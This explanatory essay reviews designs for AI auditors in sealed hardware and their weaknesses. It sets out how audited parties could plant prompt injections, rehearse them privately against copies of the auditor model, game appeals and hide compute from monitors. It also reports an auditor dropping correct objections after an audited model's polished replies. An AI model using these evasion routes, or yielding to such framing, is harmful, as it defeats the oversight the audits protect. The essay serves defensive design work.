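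The cost of running audits in sealed hardware is falling. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) ran safety benchmarks in Amazon's sealed hardware at 21.7 times the cost of using an ordinary graphics chip. Graphics chips now have their own sealed mode, which slowed them by less than 7% in tests that Duddu and He cite.

### Agentic Witnessing step by step

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a design with three roles. The *prover* owns the data, the *verifier* wants to know something about it, and the *auditor* is an AI agent that reads the data in sealed hardware. If a hospital used this design to check a software supplier, the supplier would be the prover and the hospital the verifier.

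The design relies on hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from files. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

1. The company starts the auditor. A hardware attestation lets the company and the hospital each check that it is running the published program.
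2. The company hashes every file, lists the file names with their hashes, and hashes the whole list. It signs the list and its hash and sends both to the auditor.
3. The hospital's own AI agent breaks a broad question, such as whether the company protects patient data, into narrow ones with a true or false answer.
4. For each narrow question, the auditor asks the company's server to list, search or send files, with a limit of, for example, 50 requests. It hashes each file it receives and stops the audit if the result doesn't match the list.
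5. The auditor answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a simple filter blocks anything else. The company countersigns the answer, and the hospital receives a signed certificate.

The auditor and the company also keep a *hash chain* of their exchanges. The first link, H₀, is a hash of the file list's hash together with the details of the session. Each later link covers the one before it:

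Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, request i, reply i)

If someone altered the third reply after ten exchanges, H₃ and every later link through H₁₀ would change. Both sides sign the chain as it grows, so neither can rewrite it alone.

The company sees each answer before it countersigns, so it could refuse to sign an unfavourable one. The hospital would then have to treat a missing certificate as evidence of an unfavourable answer.

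Each answer carries at most two bits of information, because there are only four possible answers. Rowstron suggests a limit of 40 questions per session, which caps the leak at 80 bits per session. A hospital trying to steal a 256-bit encryption key would need at least four sessions, so the company also has to limit the number of sessions.

The limit also restricts honest reviewers. The hospital never learns why the auditor gave an answer, but the auditor's full reasoning goes into a report that only the company can decrypt. The company therefore learns far more than the hospital about what the auditor found suspicious.

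### The test on 21 papers

Rowstron tested the design on 21 computer science papers with published code. The auditor treated the code as private and answered five broad questions about each paper. The test computer had no sealed hardware, so Rowstron emulated it. The auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, because models small enough to run inside sealed hardware were less capable. A real audit run this way would have shown Google parts of the private code.

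The first two questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether good evidence showed that the code had produced the results. The auditor answered yes in 37 of 42 cases. Its other five answers looked correct on a human check. For example, the code for one paper was an empty skeleton.

Another exception shows how much an audit depends on what the company supplies. The auditor found no good evidence that the code for a paper called Sarathi-Serve had produced the published results, because the experiment scripts were missing. The paper said the scripts were in a different branch of the project, which the auditor had not received. The omission made honest researchers look worse, but a company could also leave out files to hide something.

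As a control, Rowstron gave the verifier the wrong paper for each set of code. All 42 answers to the first two questions became "no", as they should. The other three questions were only about the code, such as whether it was complete and tested, so their answers should have stayed the same. Rowstron counted 18 that changed, which is about 29% of the 63 answers, but reports this as less than 20%, apparently by including the answers to all five questions. A company that fails on a borderline question might therefore pass by asking for another audit.

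In a second control, a Google coding tool with full access to the code and the papers answered the same questions. It agreed with the auditor on the first two questions for every paper but disagreed on 11 other answers. In one case, the auditor had mistaken a project written mainly in C++ for a Python project and missed its tests. In others, the auditor had reported insecure cryptography that the tool could not find. The tool ran on the same Gemini model as the auditor and had received the auditor's verdicts, so its agreement is weaker evidence than its disagreement.

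The auditor did well on Rowstron's own project. It found that the code did not yet include the limits on questions described in the draft paper. It also rated Rowstron's attempt to extract private information from the system as low quality. None of these tests measured how well the auditor resists a dishonest company, because Rowstron did not report planting any instructions in the code.

Each of the 21 audits took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 narrow questions. If the limit of 40 questions had applied to the whole audit, seven audits would have ended early.

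### Injected text and the signed record

Rowstron concedes that the design cannot keep injected text away from the auditor. The auditor has to read the company's files to judge them, and a filter strict enough to remove every possible instruction would also remove evidence.

The design instead preserves proof of any attempted injection. The company has to finalize its files before the audit starts, so it cannot adapt the text to the auditor's questions. Once the auditor opens a file with an injection, the hash chain covers that file, and the company has to countersign the chain to get its certificate. Rowstron calls this a "Sword of Damocles", because the company would have signed evidence against itself. Software for checking security protocols confirmed that an accepted certificate always covers any injection the auditor has read, though the auditor's verdict could still be wrong.

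The threat works only if somebody eventually opens the record. The hospital holds the encrypted detailed report, and the company holds the key and the original files. A court could order the company to produce them, and the hashes would expose any substitution. But the company might say it had lost the files, and nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. After a successful injection, the hospital also has a clean certificate, so it has little reason to go to court.

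The hospital can ask the auditor whether the files contain an injection. This takes only one question, but the injection may have misled the model that answers, so it would be better to ask a different model.

The company could also try to hide the file from searches, which run on its own server. If the auditor later opens a file that an earlier search should have found, it can detect the omission and stop the audit. This check protects against a hidden injection, because the injection works only if the auditor reads it. It helps little when the company hides an incriminating file, because the company does not want the auditor to open it.

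### Auditor in a Box: signed plans and appeals

In Agentic Witnessing, the hospital chooses its questions as it goes. *Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026) describes a system in which both sides agree on and sign a *plan* in advance. The plan sets out the data each side will supply, the exact instructions for the model, any ordinary code, and what the system may release. The sealed hardware runs only the signed plan. Under the related protocol in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, both sides must sign again to change the scope.

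In the demonstration, a user uploads her chat messages and an AI company may ask only what percentage are about work. The company receives the totals and never sees the messages. The prototype runs on real sealed hardware but is not secure, because anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data. No hostile user has seriously tried to break it.

The more relevant use is a recurring audit of an AI developer. An outside evaluator works inside the company for a while, learns which questions matter and turns one into a permanent check. The check might report once a week, with a single yes or no, whether the company is training its models on their written reasoning. METR had to rely on company statements to answer a similar question in its Frontier Risk Report.

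A model will sometimes wrongly flag an honest company, as Rowstron's auditor apparently did over cryptography. *Auditor-in-a-Box* therefore includes two kinds of appeal. The company can make a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a misspelling that caused the flag, and run the check again. Or it can propose a second question whose answer would clear it, for example by showing that a suspicious name belongs to an internal product. Both kinds of appeal run inside the sealed hardware under signed instructions.

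An honest company may have kept no record that would clear it, and a dishonest one can invent a record, so the post is too optimistic in arguing that a company has evidence to clear itself exactly when the alarm was false. Appeals also correct only false alarms, because no company appeals against a pass it didn't deserve. Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey had the same flaw.

A company could also keep appealing until an appeal succeeded. To discourage this, the system writes every rejected question and every appeal to a public ledger that nobody can edit. A company probing for weaknesses leaves a long list of failures there, whereas an honest company's record should show only an occasional correction.

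### When the company explains itself again

*Who Audits the Auditors?* tested whether an AI auditor changes its verdict when the audited party describes the same conduct differently. The 150 cases involved purchasing, access to systems and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each case, an AI model had some evidence for a decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. The auditor gave a first verdict, the model usually had a chance to respond, and the auditor then gave a final verdict.

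When the model could not respond, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When the model could respond, the auditor dropped a correct objection about 12% of the time without receiving any new evidence. In these cases the auditor often mentioned the problem, but as a caveat to an approval. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept polished explanations as evidence reduced the rate to 4%.

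A result of zero out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that the response caused the errors. The cases that persisted after the reminder are more informative. All of them concerned disclosing a model's weaknesses, and most arose when the audited model could read the auditor's full reasoning and tailor its reply to the question the auditor hadn't settled. Agentic Witnessing gives the company that reasoning at the end of every session, which might help the company prepare for the next one.

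If each appeal had an independent 12% chance of success, a company that appealed five times would win at least once about 47% of the time. The ledger would show the four or so failed appeals, but somebody has to decide how many failures to allow.

Under the post's rule, only new evidence should change a verdict, except that the auditor may openly withdraw a requirement if it explains why. This is a good rule for appeals because it leaves a reason that a person can check. But the post also points out that the rule can block a valid appeal, since a company may need no new evidence to show that the auditor misread the facts.

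### Rehearsing in private

The ledger records only what happens inside the system. The company knows which model the plan names, and anyone can download it, so the company can run an identical copy on its own computers. With the signed instructions and its own data, it can rehearse the audit almost exactly and leave no record.

Suppose an injected passage has a 1% chance of fooling the model. A company that can only try it in a real audit will fail 99% of the time and leave evidence behind. If the company can first test 500 passages in private, each with an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. It then submits only a passage that worked.

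Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one passage will probably resist similar ones, which lowers the figure. But an attacker also learns from each failure, as Zhou and colleagues showed when they rewrote hidden instructions after reading each review. A success rate measured on single attempts is therefore a poor guide to how often a company could mislead the auditor if it can rehearse.

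Rehearsal is harder in Agentic Witnessing because the company doesn't know the hospital's questions. But in Rowstron's prototype, the company chooses the outside model and supplies the account for it, so it knows which model to practise on.

*Auditor-in-a-Box* suggests that the plan list several models and that the hardware pick one at random. With five models, an injection that works on only one would still succeed a fifth of the time, although the post says it would have to work on all of them. The four-in-five chance of failure may be enough to deter a company that fears exposure.

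A vote among all five models would be harder to fool. If each model's 1% chance of being fooled were independent of the others, one passage would fool three or more models about once in 100,000 attempts. However, a company with 500 private attempts against each model would almost certainly find passages that worked on at least three of them, one for each model, and it could put all three passages in its files if they did not interfere with one another. Zhou and colleagues also found that an instruction written to fool one model often worked on others.

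If the company cannot obtain the auditor model, it can test a prompt injection on that model only during a real audit, though it could still practise on similar public models. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, five audits give the company about a 5% chance, and every attempt is on record. However, the company has to trust a model it can't inspect. The model's owner might have trained it to raise a false alarm whenever the evidence contains a particular trade secret, which would reveal that the company has that secret. Restricting the model to short answers limits the leak to a few bits, which many companies might accept from a regulator but not from a competitor.

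Each side could also run its own secret detector for injections. The detector would need strict limits on what it can send out, since it reads private data too. Secrecy prevents the other side from testing its injections against the actual detector in advance, but Zhou and colleagues' detector missed most injections that a model had written to avoid notice.

**Reading the evidence again later.** *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026) is a draft design for checking AI agreements between rival countries. Devices on a data centre's network cables record the traffic of its AI servers. The operator stores the traffic, and only hashes of it leave the building. The inspecting side later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to put the matching data into a secure computer on site, where software examines it.

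The draft acknowledges that an operator could practise attacks on a replica of this system. But inspectors can re-examine old records with newer models, which the operator could not have practised against because they did not exist when the records were made. The same approach would strengthen Rowstron's signed record if the company had to keep its files for several years. The hospital could then have next year's model repeat this year's audit, and so would have a reason to open the record even after a clean certificate.

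### Cleaning documents before the model reads them

As well as reducing each grant application to the text a person would see, Bicakci's design hashes the file before and after this cleaning.

The software looks for phrases that resemble instructions and for unusual amounts of white space. The evaluation then includes a score for attempted injection, so an attempt can count against the applicant even if it doesn't affect the model. This deters injection more than silently removing the text would, but a false alarm would harm an honest applicant, so a person should check the flagged passage before the score counts.

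The cleaning takes place outside the sealed hardware, so a dishonest agency could remove a strong paragraph and call it cleaning. The two hashes help prevent this because an outside auditor who obtains the original file can repeat the cleaning and check that the result has the second hash.

Bicakci has not tested the design. Cleaning also works better for some kinds of evidence than for others. A grant application loses little without its metadata, but a bank letter's metadata may show that somebody edited it recently, and an incident report's revision history may contain a sentence the company deleted. An auditor needs this information, so the original files should go to separate software that looks for forgery. Program code is hard to clean because an injected comment looks like any other comment.

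The finished evaluations go into a tamper-evident log, which Bicakci suggests building as a tree of hashes. With four applications, software hashes the first and second together, does the same with the third and fourth, and combines the two results into one final hash. The third applicant can check that its entry is in the log using only the hash of the fourth entry and the combined hash of the first two, so it learns nothing about its rivals. In a log of 1,000 entries, each applicant needs about ten hashes.

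A log like this can reveal tampering only if someone other than the operator holds a copy of the final hash. Otherwise, the operator can change an entry and recalculate every hash above it. OpenAI could have sent outsiders a new hash of its agents' message board every night.

### What a hash cannot prove

A hash proves that a file has not changed since the company committed to it, but not that the file was true or that the company supplied every relevant file. Russell Wasendorf could have hashed his forged bank statements on the day he printed them, and an AI auditor in sealed hardware would have confirmed years later that they were unchanged.

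Committing to evidence earlier helps. Suppose the hospital's supplier had hashed each incident report on the day it was written, included the previous report's hash in the calculation, and sent the result to its insurer. The supplier could no longer rewrite an old report before an audit, or supply nine of the year's fourteen reports as the full set. It could still write a false report or never log an incident.

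When outsiders know the same facts, the auditor can get them from those outsiders instead of relying on the company's copy. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built in which the sealed hardware logs in to a bank or another approved website, downloads the records and gives them to a language model. The result comes with proof of where the data came from. The bank does not have to change anything. This method is similar to the electronic confirmation that finally caught Wasendorf.

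The list of approved websites then becomes critical. If Wirecard's trustee had been on it, the hardware would have authenticated invented balances. A party can also alter genuine records by spending money. Breckenridge and colleagues tested a certificate of expertise based on a person's Amazon purchases and found that a modest budget for extra purchases raised the score noticeably. Similarly, a company can borrow money for the day of the audit to raise its bank balance.

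Completeness is even harder to establish when an audit covers what an AI developer does with its computers. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a machine can run an approved, monitored program in one sealed area and an unmonitored program in another. The attestation for the first program is valid but contains no information about the second.

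A small gap could matter. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator hides 1% of that capacity, it has 10¹⁷ operations per second for secret work. At that rate, the secret work would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty, in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

The network devices in the draft design for rival countries address part of this problem, because they record traffic whether or not the operator declares it. Random checks of these records can then be efficient. If one record in 1,000 shows a violation, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one violation, although the software still has to recognise it. The draft doesn't cover data centres that the inspectors don't know about.

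The draft also avoids relying on sealed hardware that both sides have to trust. Whoever holds a chip maker's signing keys can produce a valid attestation for a program that never ran, and Breckenridge and colleagues cite a practical attack that extracts keys from a machine through physical access to its memory. They therefore assume that the machine is in a reputable cloud provider's data centre, where the attacker can't reach it. That assumption would work for the hospital's supplier but not for an audit of Google in Google's own cloud, because Google controls physical access to the machine.

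*Auditor-in-a-Box* relies on the human evaluator to come back regularly, check that the company still runs its real work through the audited system, and look for anything the existing questions miss. It doesn't claim that its weekly yes-or-no answer can rule out other activity.
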